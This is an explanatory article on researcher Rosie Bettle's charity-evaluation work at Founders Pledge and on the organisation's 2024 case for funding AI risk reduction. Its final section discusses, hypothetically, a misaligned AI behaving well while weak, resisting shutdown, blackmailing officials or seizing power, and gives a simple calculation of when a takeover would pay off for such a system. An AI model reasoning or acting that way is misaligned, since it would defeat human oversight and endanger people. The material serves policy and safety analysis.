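# Rosie Bettle, Founders Pledge and the funding of AI risk reduction

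## Who Rosie Bettle is and who wrote what at Founders Pledge

Rosie Bettle is a researcher and grantmaker in global health. Until about November 2024 she worked at Founders Pledge, a charity that researches where to give and whose members, mostly technology founders, pledge part of the proceeds of their companies to charity. Founders Pledge also funds efforts to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2024 it published a guide for donors on the subject. Tom Barnes wrote the guide, and his name and biography appear at the end of its announcement, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*. Bettle's signed work is on global health and development, and no known report or recommendation on AI risk carries her name.

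### How Founders Pledge works

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. David Goldberg, its founder, was chief executive for the first decade. He announced in Founders Pledge's *Change and Continuity* that Charlotte Monico would take over for 2026.

New members make a legally binding commitment to donate a share of their personal proceeds from a "liquidity event", when shares in a company turn into cash, usually through a sale or a stock market listing. The minimum is 2% and the average is about 7%, according to a 2023 version of the Wikipedia article *Founders Pledge*. Membership is free. Donors cover the running costs, and members paid a little over 45% of them in 2025.

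By October 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, the organisation had more than 2,300 members in over 50 countries, who had pledged more than $13.6 billion and donated over $2 billion. Donations had more than doubled since May 2023, when the figures were 1,776 members, $9.3 billion pledged and $891 million donated. The pledged sum is much larger than the donated sum because a pledge falls due only when a founder cashes out, and some founders never will.

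Members also give to charities that Founders Pledge doesn't recommend. For every dollar it received for its own costs in 2025, Founders Pledge counted $31.10 moved to charities of all kinds, including $16.90 to those its researchers recommend. The recommended charities received $196 million that year. The rest, a little under half of the total, went to other charities that members chose.

Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* describes how its researchers get from a topic to a recommendation. They start with problems that initially look promising. They read the literature for two days to two months, then interview experts, paying attention to why the experts disagree. Next they ask how many people the problem affects and how severely, whether plausible solutions exist, and whether a philanthropist could still make a difference given what others already spend. They look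 for organisations to fund only after this. Before a grant goes ahead, colleagues and sometimes outside reviewers try to refute the case for it, which is known as red teaming.

The process can end in a public recommendation of a charity, which members may follow or ignore. It can also end in a grant from a pooled fund, where many donors contribute and staff choose the recipients. Founders Pledge runs separate funds for climate change, global health and development, and global catastrophic risks such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Bettle helped manage the global health fund.

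### The terms of charity evaluation

A *cost-effectiveness analysis* estimates the good done per unit of money, using explicit assumptions. The researcher works out what a programme costs to deliver, estimates its effect, usually from published trials, and then reduces the result to allow for doubt. Suppose a charity seems to save two lives per $1,000 and the researcher is 50% confident of that. Founders Pledge would enter one life per $1,000, which assumes that the charity saves nobody if the researcher is wrong. Overheads count only as part of the total cost.

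This reasoning relies on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Founders Pledge gives the example of two charities, each with $1,000 to spend. The first has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving none, which averages to three lives. The second has a 30% chance of saving ten, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving none, which averages to four. Founders Pledge would choose the second, despite the greater risk of saving no one. The defence is that the organisation makes many such bets, so its overall results should approach the average. This argument is strongest when the bets are numerous and independent of each other, and weaker for a donor trying to prevent a single catastrophe, who cannot repeat the bet.

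A *marginal donation* is the next sum given, judged by what it achieves beyond what would have been funded anyway. A charity with an excellent average record may have no use for more money, and Founders Pledge thinks this is common among famous charities that raise many millions a year. In other cases, the next dollar does about as much as the last one. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, is an example because it has low fixed costs and a huge number of people still to reach. Sometimes the next dollar does more because it makes possible a better project than any before it. Perhaps most often, it does somewhat less, since sensible charities do their best work first.

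To compare a programme against blindness with one against malaria, an analyst needs a common unit of health, usually the *DALY*, or disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Someone who dies thirty years early loses roughly thirty DALYs, and ten years with a condition that takes away a tenth of full health adds up to one. Analysts can then compare programmes by how much they spend to avert each DALY. Bettle estimated that fluoridated salt and milk, which prevent tooth decay, avert a DALY for about $9, which is very cheap. She also agreed with a reader that the unit has limits. Her estimate for oral health left out some likely benefits, such as better attendance at school and work.

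The last term, *multiple of cash transfers*, compares the good a programme does per dollar with the good done by giving the money to poor households with no conditions attached, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Cash is the benchmark because almost any programme ought to be able to show why it is worth funding instead of giving people the money. When Bettle wrote on the forum about opportunities ">10X in expectation", she meant grants that she expected to do more than ten times as much good as the same sum in cash.

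All of this works best where someone has run trials. For existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of civilisation, Founders Pledge regards meaningful cost-effectiveness estimates as "practically impossible". Its researchers in this area rely more on argument. One of them makes the case for a grant and the others argue against it. They also use rules of thumb about which kinds of work are likely to matter most. So although Founders Pledge employed Bettle to calculate costs per DALY, it did not expect its AI researchers to produce comparable numbers.

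### The authors of the risk reports

Barnes joined Founders Pledge in September 2021, after a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick and an internship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In 2024 he went on secondment to the UK government as an AI policy expert. His guide for Founders Pledge, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came out the same year in a condensed version and a 140-page technical version.

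Christian Ruhl most likely wrote an earlier guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, which Founders Pledge published in 2023. He was then the organisation's senior researcher on global catastrophic risks, according to the listing of posts on the EA Forum's *Founders Pledge* page. The forum version of the guide refers to a single author without naming them, so the attribution is an inference from Ruhl's job and subject. Nothing connects the guide with Bettle.

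Barnes is no longer on the staff list. By December 2025, Founders Pledge's *Meet the team* listed Libbie Prescott as lead on global catastrophic risk and Sammy Martin as a researcher on the same subject. Martin, who joined in 2025, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and looks for funding opportunities in fields including AI safety, according to the Founders Pledge profile *Sammy Martin*. Prescott and Martin are the people to consult about the organisation's current thinking on AI.

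### Bettle's career and writings

Bettle studied animal minds before she worked in philanthropy. GiveWell's *Our People* lists a first degree in biological sciences from Oxford, a master's in human evolutionary biology from Harvard and a doctorate in biopsychology from the University of Michigan. Her doctorate was on cognitive evolution, and she has said that it involved a lot of running around after monkeys.

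Bettle was an applied researcher in global health and development at Founders Pledge and later led that area. She also co-managed its Global Health and Development Fund, an interest she declared when recommending the fund to other donors on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and its researchers post and debate drafts on the forum.) A full evaluation for the fund ran to about 25 pages, including a cost-effectiveness analysis, and colleagues then tried to find flaws in it. Urgent grants went through a shorter version of this process. The recipients she named included Suvita, which promotes childhood vaccination in India, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, and Family Empowerment Media, which broadcasts about family planning.

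One grantee on her list, 1DaySooner, does some work related to catastrophic risk. It campaigns for faster vaccine development and also works on pandemic preparedness. But the fund's grant was for speeding up the roll-out of malaria vaccines. When another forum user raised the group's pandemic work, Bettle replied that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had supported that work.

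Bettle has four posts on the forum from these years, all on health or on method:

- *Oral healthcare in LMIC is a promising new cause area* appeared in 2022. LMIC stands for low- and middle-income countries.
- A link to a Founders Pledge article on how the organisation uses, and sometimes does not use, DALYs followed between then and early 2023.
- *Mass media interventions probably deserve more attention*, on health campaigns by radio and television, was out by March 2023, when she added a correction about costs.
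- *A systematic framework for assessing discounts*, on how far to trust the results of trials, dates from about August 2023.

Bettle joined GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programmes in global health, around November 2024, judging by her remark in a GiveWell podcast episode recorded on 16 July 2025 that she had been there for "about eight months or so". She first worked on questions of method that affected many grants, and then on fast grants to replace aid that the US government had cancelled. By November 2026 she was a senior program officer for malaria vector control, which means controlling the mosquitoes that spread malaria, chiefly with nets. Katrina Sill now leads global health at Founders Pledge and manages the fund.

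In January 2026, Bettle's forum profile still listed her as a researcher at Founders Pledge, more than a year after she had left. Readers who rely on the profile could easily assume she is still on the staff, which publishes on AI.

### Her two remarks on AI

Bettle has touched on AI in two forum comments. Neither concerns funding to reduce AI risk.

The first, which is also the earliest comment on her profile, is about consciousness. Another writer had complained that academics do well by developing one theory and sticking to it. Bettle offered a counterexample. With money from the Templeton Foundation, leading advocates of two rival theories of consciousness had designed a set of experiments together and agreed in advance which results would favour which side. (Global workspace theory ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, integrated information theory to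 how far a system's parts form a single whole.)

She then added, with the disclaimer that she used to be a comparative psychologist, that she saw a tension between two positions people often hold together: a firm view that AI is not conscious and will not be for a long time, and an assumption that animals with very different brains from ours are. If consciousness requires a brain built like a human one, many animals may not be conscious, but if other structures can support it, ruling out machines takes a further argument. Bettle mentioned one such argument, that consciousness is particular to living things. She allowed that it might be right but wrote, "I am a little skeptical that it's that simple."

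She had seen the same dispute among people who study animal cognition, some of whom ask whether animals are all "Chinese rooms". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. If a machine could behave cleverly without understanding, perhaps a monkey could too. Her remark is about consistency, and she did not say that any AI system is conscious. It bears on what people might one day owe to machines rather than on the harm that machines might do.

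The second comment replies to a reader of her oral health report, in the discussion under *Oral healthcare in LMIC is a promising new cause area*. The reader suggested that machine learning could take over dental diagnosis and so make dentists cheaper to train. Bettle agreed that the technology had great potential in dentistry and in medicine more widely, and mentioned a Gates grant for a diagnostic ultrasound device for maternal conditions. But she doubted that the average patient would yet trust a machine's diagnosis over a person's, and she expected such tools to take a long time to reach poor countries. For teeth, she preferred to spend the money on prevention. The cost of training local dentists seemed borderline to her, while fluoride in salt or milk was cheap and already known to work.

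## How Bettle judges evidence and the next dollar, 2022 to 2024

Bettle assumes that most published trials make a programme look better than it is. In about August 2023 she set out a procedure for correcting their results, *A systematic framework for assessing discounts*. It deals mainly with randomised controlled trials, in which researchers decide by lot who receives a programme. She considers separately whether an exact repeat of the trial would find the same effect, which she calls internal reliability or internal validity, and whether the programme would work as well in another place or at a larger scale, which is external validity.

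### From a trial result to an estimate

Bettle thinks trials overstate effects mainly because of low statistical power combined with a preference for publishing positive results. Power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Suppose several small studies measure an effect whose true size is 0.2. Chance will push some results down to 0.1 and others up to 0.3, but only 0.3 is large enough to count as statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see 0.3, an overestimate that researchers call the winner's curse. Median power is about 18% in economics and 36% in psychology, below the conventional target of 80%.

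Bettle estimated the size of the correction from studies that repeated published experiments with much higher statistical power. The repeated effects averaged 49% of the original size in 100 psychology studies, 66% in 18 economics experiments and about 50% in 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. She therefore expects to multiply many trial results by 0.5 or 0.6, and the results of strong trials by a somewhat higher number. A separate correction covers the chance that the true effect runs in the opposite direction. She thinks at most 15% of the trials Founders Pledge uses need it, mainly small and noisy first studies.

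There is less evidence on whether a result from one setting will hold in another. Bettle relies on the economist Eva Vivalt's 2020 analysis of 20 types of development programme. The median gap between the effect predicted from other studies and the one found in the next study was 99%, so a predicted effect of 1 could easily turn out to be 0 or 2. Bettle treats this figure as an upper bound because it compares one study's result with another's, while she starts from a result she has already corrected.

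Because there is so little data, Bettle asks researchers to think about how the programme works and list the conditions it needs. Vitamin supplements should help wherever many people lack the vitamin, but a teaching programme also needs motivated teachers. Researchers should then ask whether people in the trial behaved differently because someone was watching, whether staff will take less care as the programme grows, and whether a large programme would affect the local economy in ways a trial can't detect. They should also write down how large an effect they would have expected if they hadn't seen the trial, and give that expectation some weight.

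Her worked example is a radio campaign that raised women's use of modern contraception by 5.9 percentage points. How much should a charity expect from a similar show in another African country? The trial had 80% power, so she allowed only about 5% for the winner's curse (she entered 1.06). Women might also have told interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. She allowed 10% for this, then raised it to 15% after comparing her total with the replication studies. That gives

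1 / (1.06 × 1.15) = 0.82,

which reduces 5.9 points to 4.8. For the move to a new country she allowed 20% because women in the trial lived unusually close to clinics, 20% because later shows might suit local culture less well, and 5% for effects that appear only at scale:

1 / (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.05) = 0.66.

Applying both corrections leaves about 54% of the published effect, or 3.2 percentage points.

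Bettle originally added the last three allowances together and got 74%. A reader called Stan pointed out that the effects act independently, so she should multiply them. She agreed and edited the post. Addition ignores the fact that each allowance applies to what remains after the previous one. There also seems to have been an arithmetic error, since the sum Stan quoted, 100/145, is 69%. Stan also found "discount" confusing, because Bettle mostly used it for the share of an effect that she kept. Bettle was still considering whether "adjustment" would be clearer.

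The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the framework. One, who was anonymous, thought the guidelines were too imprecise to use as they stood. The other, Max Maier, thought the steps were plausible and much better than taking trials at face value, but he wasn't sure they would work better than a simpler rule such as halving every effect. His doubt is serious because Bettle's typical correction for internal validity is already close to a half, and her last step is to compare the result with the discounts Founders Pledge already uses, which will tend to pull unusual cases back towards the average. The framework is most useful where trials differ widely in quality. For example, halving every effect would have meant discounting the radio trial as heavily as a typical psychology experiment.

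### The adjustment for Development Media International

Development Media International (DMI) broadcasts health advice in poor countries. Its child survival programme teaches parents to recognise dangerous symptoms and take the child to a clinic. Bettle applied an internal validity adjustment of 30% and an external one of 54%. Both are shares of the effect that she kept:

0.30 × 0.54 = 0.162,

so about 16% of the measured effect survived. Founders Pledge then rated the programme at 4 times cash transfers. Bettle mentioned this to correct a forum user who had quoted an older figure of 12.

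The adjustment can't explain the whole change. Sixteen per cent of 12 is about 2, but the final rating was 4, which implies roughly 25 before the adjustment if it applied to the entire estimate. Other inputs must have differed too, possibly including cost. In March 2023 Bettle noted that her earlier figure for DMI included the cost of running a trial, and that the programme was much cheaper without one.

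She adjusted so strongly because of uncertainty about that trial. Sarrassat and colleagues ran it in Burkina Faso from March 2012 to January 2015, in 14 areas with separate radio stations. The campaign aired in seven of them, chosen at random. Child deaths fell steeply in both groups, and the researchers found no effect of the campaign on them (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.22). But they estimated that the campaign raised clinic visits for young children by 35% in its first year, antenatal visits by 6% and births in clinics by 7%.

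### Why broadcasts are hard to test

GiveWell had decided not to prioritise DMI further, citing the limits of the evidence on child deaths. In her report on mass media campaigns, Bettle argued that the trial was unlikely to find an effect on deaths even if there was one. It had adequate power to detect a 20% fall, far more than anyone should expect from radio. For a 5% fall, she calculated a power of about 0.1 by one method and 0.027 by another. The second figure is close to the 0.025 probability of getting a favourable significant result by chance alone at the usual threshold.

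The number of areas limited what the trial could detect, and the researchers could find only so many stations. Surveying thousands more people in each area would have added little, because people in one area resemble each other and hear the same station. DMI's chief executive wrote that no country in the world would have allowed a trial able to detect a fall of less than 15%. Researchers can avoid this problem by inviting randomly chosen people to a screening, but an invited audience may pay more attention than a family at home with the radio on.

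The trial evidence is therefore weak partly because of the method, and Bettle thought funders had been too quick to count this against broadcasting. But a trial that can't detect an effect is no evidence that the effect exists. She based her estimates on changes in behaviour, which the trials could measure better, and used other data on how much those changes reduce deaths.

Small effects matter here because broadcasting reaches so many people so cheaply. Bettle modelled the value of a campaign as

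N × B × E / C,

where N is the number of people reached, B the share who change their behaviour, E the lives saved per person who changes, and C the cost. To match cash transfers, Founders Pledge's lowest bar at the time, a programme had to save a young child's life for $38,571. DMI's trial cost about $7 for each parent or pregnant woman it reached, so B × E had to exceed about 0.00018 (Bettle gave 0.00015). A campaign would pass if 2% of the audience changed their behaviour and one in a hundred of those changes saved a life. Without the costs of the trial, DMI's figure was around £0.11 per person.

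Her strongest evidence that broadcasts change behaviour was the contraception trial from the worked example, also in Burkina Faso. Eight of 16 local stations carried a family planning campaign for two and a half years, and the researchers gave radios to about 1,500 women who had none. Women who received a radio used more contraception where the campaign ran but about 5 percentage points less where it didn't, so ordinary programming seems to have reduced contraceptive use.

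In a third trial, Banerjee and colleagues showed young adults *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about HIV. Viewers were 3.1 percentage points more likely to take an HIV test, and chlamydia was 55% less common among female viewers, but condom use did not rise. Bettle gave this trial less weight because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for how many they tested, and because the viewers watched at an organised screening.

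Her rough estimates put different campaigns at 4 to 31 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. She gives both 26 and 27 times for Family Empowerment Media. She gave a 70% chance that the benefits would end with the campaign, 25% that they would fade over four years, and 5% that attitudes to contraception would shift for eight years. Assuming no lasting benefit, her estimate was still 23 times.

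A reader named David objected that mass media campaigns vary too much to judge as a class. He argued that they are easy to do badly, that some do harm, and that one that works in one culture may fail in another, so he thought "fund more mass media" was too simple a lesson. Bettle agreed that she would not fund such campaigns in general. She had started with the whole class because all such campaigns are hard to test. To choose between them, she would look for an audience that lacks a piece of information, wants it and can act on it, and for a message that suits the local culture and reaches enough people. A British campaign that told people to eat more fruit and vegetables seems to have failed, perhaps because they already knew they should.

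Her reply deals with David's point, but her later framework points to another problem. Low power can hide a real effect on deaths, and it also makes any significant effects a study does find more likely to be exaggerated. The 35% rise in clinic visits comes from the same 14 areas, so it may be exaggerated. The areas that heard the campaign also began with more child deaths, 125 per thousand births against 93 in the other areas, and might have improved more anyway, as Bettle recognised in the report. Given these problems, an internal validity adjustment as low as 30% looks reasonable.

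### What the standard measure misses

DALYs weight each condition by how bad it is. In *Oral Healthcare*, Bettle (2022) argued that these weights understate dental pain where people can't see a dentist. Tanzania has about one dentist for every 360,000 people. Untreated decay can reach the nerve and cause pain for months. In one Iranian survey, 55% of adults reported toothache in the previous six months, and 42% of those called it severe or very severe. Tooth decay rarely kills, so funders who focus on preventing deaths tend to overlook it.

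She therefore made a second estimate in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting a year. The loss from chronic pain was 0.2 points in one study and 0.5 in another. Bettle took the average, 0.35, and cut it by 80% to 0.07 because some dental problems clear up or hurt only a little. She called this an 80% discount, though in the later framework that phrase would usually mean keeping 80%. On this estimate, fluoridating salt or milk costs about $31 per WELLBY in the first year and $2 in later years. She found no data on how dental pain specifically affects wellbeing, and described the 0.07 as very rough.

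When another researcher valued bednets in WELLBYs, Bettle thought he had undercounted the grief of losing a child. She understood his estimate to cover five years of grief within the household. She estimated that the nets would be about three times as good if the grief lasted ten years and its effects on other people were 50% larger.

### Where the fund's money adds most

A low cost per person helped can mislead a donor about what the next dollar will achieve. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had used a figure of $657 per person helped for the Freedom Fund's work against modern slavery. Bettle thought this very optimistic, partly because the evidence was observational. She also expected other funders to pay for most of the good programmes within a few years, in which case a donation would only bring the work forward.

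For the Global Health and Development Fund, Bettle looked for gaps that other funders leave: organisations past seed funding but too young for the large foundations, urgent needs, and work that is hard to test with trials, such as advocacy. The fund also supported established charities, including the Against Malaria Foundation. She agonised over the question "does this really beat bednets?", and the answer was usually no. With her colleague Christian Ruhl, she also studied germicidal ultraviolet light, which might reduce both everyday infections and pandemics, and they suggested rules of thumb for giving when cost-effectiveness is uncertain.

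Vasco Grilo, another forum user, doubted that the fund was filling gaps. He added up its grants from November 2020 to September 2023 and found that about 72% of the $1.7 million had gone to organisations that funders aligned with effective altruism already supported. Bettle accepted that most of the money had gone to such groups. But she replied that the fund had reached some of them early, including r.i.c.e., a group working on newborn care that was desperately short of money before GiveWell supported it. She also said she would not choose a new organisation over a familiar one that did more good per dollar.

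Grilo pointed out that three of Bettle's other examples had come from Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator within the same movement. Bettle agreed that the incubator and the charities themselves deserved the credit for the founding work and the first analyses, and said the fund's role came at the next stage. The fund's contribution depends on whether someone else would have paid in time. Grilo's percentage can't show this, because an organisation may have backers and still be short of money.

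In November 2024, just after Bettle had left, the fund failed a review by Giving What We Can, which decided not to recommend it. In *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024) explained that they had checked three grants and found enough errors and poorly justified guesses to doubt that the grants met the fund's own bar of being 10 times as cost-effective as giving cash. They also worried about Bettle's departure and about too little internal review. They concluded only that they couldn't show the fund was as good as GiveWell's recommendations, not that it was worse.

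Bettle replied that most or all of the errors were hers. She had meant the calculations as rough aids to quick decisions and did not take the exact numbers seriously. She asked why three early calculations should count for more than what happened after the grants. She did not yet consider any of the grants a miss, though many were recent. She thought small grants should not need as much evidence as grants of several million dollars, because otherwise funders would stop making them and young organisations would suffer. Matt Lerner, research director at Founders Pledge, added that spending time becoming more certain about a grant of $50,000 to $200,000 leaves less time to find the next one.

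Whitfield answered that the successes came largely from a small pool of incubated charities, so there might not be more like them for the next dollar to fund. He also noted that the fund made grants only when the calculation was above 10 times cash, which made the numbers decisive however rough they were.

A commenter called Jason gave an example of how this could go wrong. An evaluator scores 100 possible grants, all truly worth about 10, with estimates that typically miss by 3 in either direction. If the evaluator funds the 16 with the highest scores, they will seem to be worth 13 or more. This is another case of the winner's curse, here in the choice of grants. Bettle had noticed a similar pattern, in which most opportunities look less cost-effective as researchers spend more hours on them. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, replied that the problem shrinks when grants differ widely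 in value and when evaluators choose cautious inputs. Giving What We Can had found some of the fund's inputs optimistic.

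## The 2024 Founders Pledge case for funding AI risk reduction

Tom Barnes published *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. He based his argument on how fast AI was improving and how companies and governments were handling it, since, unlike Bettle, he had no trial results to use. He concluded that donors should fund work that nobody else would. Three days after the report was announced, Effective Altruism Forum user Matthew Barnett disputed three parts of the argument.

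### From advanced AI to a reason to give

In 2024, Barnes thought that general, highly capable AI systems would probably arrive within a couple of decades and might arrive within a few years. When a reader called Caruso asked what he meant by "advanced AI", Barnes answered in the comments under Founders Pledge's announcement that he was "somewhat loose with definitions" and meant roughly what others call transformative AI. This makes the prediction hard to check, since two people could disagree about whether a given system fulfilled it.

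He then argues that such systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them, for example to make biological weapons, or because the systems themselves seek power. To prevent power-seeking, developers have to choose an acceptable objective for the system and make sure the system adopts it. Barnes thinks they must do both "on the first try", because a system with the wrong goals would try to disable humans before they could catch it misbehaving and shut it down. It might break into computers, blackmail people, sway elections, siphon money from financial markets or build dangerous new technologies. Barnes doesn't think it would necessarily succeed, because humans might still manage to shut it down.

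He calls these "APS" systems, meaning that they have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position. The term comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems at roughly 5% by 2070. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. Carlsmith splits the danger into steps, such as whether anyone will build the systems and whether some will seek power once deployed. He estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones happen, then multiplies the probabilities. Six steps that are each 60% likely, for example, give a total of about 5%, so a person can think every step likely and still think a catastrophe improbable. In his own key points, Barnes uses words such as "likely" and gives no probabilities.

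Barnes also thinks that companies have a reason to take too much risk. They keep the profits from a powerful system while society bears most of the costs, as when a chemical company pollutes a river. Economists call such costs negative externalities. Competition adds to the problem because a company that spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Barnes expects companies to take some precautions but to spend too little on them.

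Governments could correct this, but Barnes thinks they lack resources and expertise and are vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules they must follow. According to Founders Pledge, his main conclusion from his secondment to the UK government was that governments were not prepared for the dangers advanced AI would very soon pose. This is one person's impression of one government, but the UK had put more effort into AI safety than most countries, so others were probably no better prepared.

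If companies and governments both leave the work undone, Barnes concludes, donors "can and must step in". That conclusion needs one more premise, which is that their money would make a difference. The difference could be extremely small. At Founders Pledge's lowest bar in global health, $38,571 for a young child's life, $100 million has to save about 2,600 lives. The world has about 8 billion people. If we count all their lives equally, the same $100 million spent on AI would pass if it lowered the probability that everyone dies by

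2,600 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in three million. To do ten times as well as cash transfers, it would have to lower the probability by about one in 300,000.

Nobody can distinguish a change that small from zero. Some grants might raise the risk, for instance by helping a company build more capable systems. A donor therefore has less need to know whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 10% than whether a particular piece of work helps at all. Barnes has to rely on judgement to decide whether it does.

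### Would companies race if they shared the danger?

Barnett doubted that companies push the worst risk onto others, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. Fully rational and informed developers would then have no clear reason to race. He thought the main problem was ignorance, since the effects of widespread AI use over decades are hard to predict.

The distinction affects what donors should fund. If companies impose costs on other people, governments can tax or regulate AI development. If companies don't understand the effects of what they are doing, research into how AI will affect the world may be the better remedy. Barnett also pointed out that AI has large benefits for people outside the companies, which a tax would have to take into account.

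Barnes replied only to Caruso in the thread, not to this comment or Barnett's other two. His report contains part of a reply, in the passage on how competition leaves even well-meaning companies with less to spend on safety.

Sharing a danger does not remove the incentive to create it. Suppose the leaders of a company would gain G by building a system, value their own survival at L, and think that building it adds p to the probability of catastrophe. If they care only about themselves, they will go ahead when

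G > p × L.

This comparison leaves out the other 8 billion people, who also stand to lose their lives. A race also makes p smaller. If a rival will build the system anyway at a 10% risk, and a second company would raise the risk to 11%, the second company's decision adds only one percentage point. Every company can reason this way, and together they may create a danger none of them wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in these terms and adds that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone.

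Many people in the industry know there is a danger. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that AI chief executives are scared of what they are a few years away from building. He said they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe anything can. In the summer of 2026, staff at the leading companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi (2026) counted 1,095 signatures from a workforce of about 26,000, or 4%, with a higher share among the best-known researchers.

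These people have not stopped building AI, so ignorance of the danger can't be the whole explanation, though ignorance of its size may be part of it. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and a chief executive who believed the true figure was 0.1% could race with a fairly clear conscience. Research that narrowed this disagreement would help, as Barnett suggests. But a company that became convinced of a 10% risk would still worry about a less convinced rival, and a tax in one country would not bind companies in another. Proposals for a joint slowdown address this competition more directly. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay recommending that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify, so that reaching superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Barnes had already included coordination between major players among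 his priorities for donors.

### One try at alignment, or many?

Barnett thought the phrase "first try" was confused. It might mean that the first general AI system will kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He considered this false because the general systems of 2024 were far too weak to kill everyone, and their abilities were growing rapidly but in fairly small steps. Developers would therefore make many attempts at alignment, and learn from each one, before any system became more powerful than humanity. AI might also do much of the research on the last and most dangerous systems, so the attempt to align them would not be entirely humanity's.

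The phrase might instead mean that nobody can reverse the decision to deploy AI widely. Barnett replied that the same is true of electricity and the internet. He thought that a fact about nearly every technology does little to support any specific policy on AI.

He is right about the number of attempts, and there is now evidence that developers learn from them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Sammy Martin's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026).

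A test could reveal that fault, but Barnes's remark about shutdown points to faults that tests might miss. A system that expects humans to correct it has a reason to behave well while they can, so its good behaviour when weak may be little evidence of what it would do when strong. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, more precisely calls this problem the "first safety-critical try". Developers can test a system thousands of times in situations where it has no chance of going rogue, but its motives must also keep it from going rogue the first time it has a real chance, and developers can't safely rehearse that. The essay treats this as a difficulty even for systems that are not faking good behaviour, because motives that work in one setting may not work in another.

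Barnett's objection does not refute this version of Barnes's claim, but this version is weaker because it allows that experience with earlier systems is useful. The remaining disagreement is about how much of that experience carries over, which nobody yet knows.

Founders Pledge later set out a way to make more of the tries survivable. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* divides the path to an existential catastrophe into three stages. Someone deploys a dangerous system, the system gains widespread power, and the resulting global catastrophe threatens humanity's long-term potential. The total probability is

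P(deployment) × P(widespread power, given deployment) × P(existential catastrophe, given widespread power).

Halving any one of these halves the total. Founders Pledge believes that most funders concentrate on preventing deployment, so additional money may do more good if spent on the other two. It wants to raise what it calls the takeover threshold, the level of ability at which an AI could disempower humanity. Its suggestions include better ways to shut systems down, plans for containing them, training key officials to resist blackmail and bribery, and keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. If these measures work, humans could recover from some failures that would otherwise have been final, giving them another of the tries that Barnett expects.

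Founders Pledge also argues that resilience is easier to achieve than prevention because emergency planners can build on existing methods. This is less convincing, because planners developed those methods mostly for hazards such as fires, which don't look for the weakest point in a defence. An AI that can get past one safeguard may be able to get past the others for the same reason, and then the second and third probabilities would stay close to 1 however much donors spent to lower them. The claim of neglect has stronger support. Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

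### Trade, law and self-preservation

Barnett's remaining objection was that Barnes, in listing the ways an AI might take over, had overlooked the lawful ones. Most people want money and housing, and most of them get these things by working and trading because that is usually easier and safer than theft. An AI with goals of its own might do the same. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power and resources, because these are useful for almost anything. Barnett wrote that even if this is true, it doesn't follow that they will seek them by harming others.

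He added that human cooperation does not depend on everyone wanting the same things. If it did, there would be little need for criminal law. He compared AI systems to genetically engineered people who become cleverer over time and take jobs in the courts and the police, making the legal system better at dealing with clever offenders. If Barnes believes power-seeking is mostly harmless in humans but destructive in machines, he needs to explain why.

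The explanation probably involves the balance of power. Suppose an AI gets a value V from obeying the law, T from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. It does better by attempting a takeover if its chance of success is above V / T. If V is 20 and T is 100, that threshold is 20%. The threshold hardly matters for a human thief, who almost never has any prospect of taking everything, but it would matter for a system much more capable than the people policing it. The law also makes obedience worthwhile for people by protecting their property and lives. AI systems have no such protection, and their developers can retrain or delete them, so V may be low.

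Founders Pledge's resilience proposals affect both sides of this comparison. Stronger defences would reduce a takeover's chance of success, and guaranteeing some resources even to misaligned systems would give them less reason to take control. In the example, raising V from 20 to 60 would mean that a takeover made sense only if its chance of success was above 60%. This is close to Barnett's view, since it assumes that a misaligned system might accept a bargain, though the system might not trust humans to keep their side.

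In a footnote, Barnett went further and doubted instrumental convergence, at least for systems not trained to have open-ended goals. He didn't expect GPT-5 or GPT-6, then future OpenAI models, to develop a desire for resources or self-preservation unless fine-tuning reinforced it.

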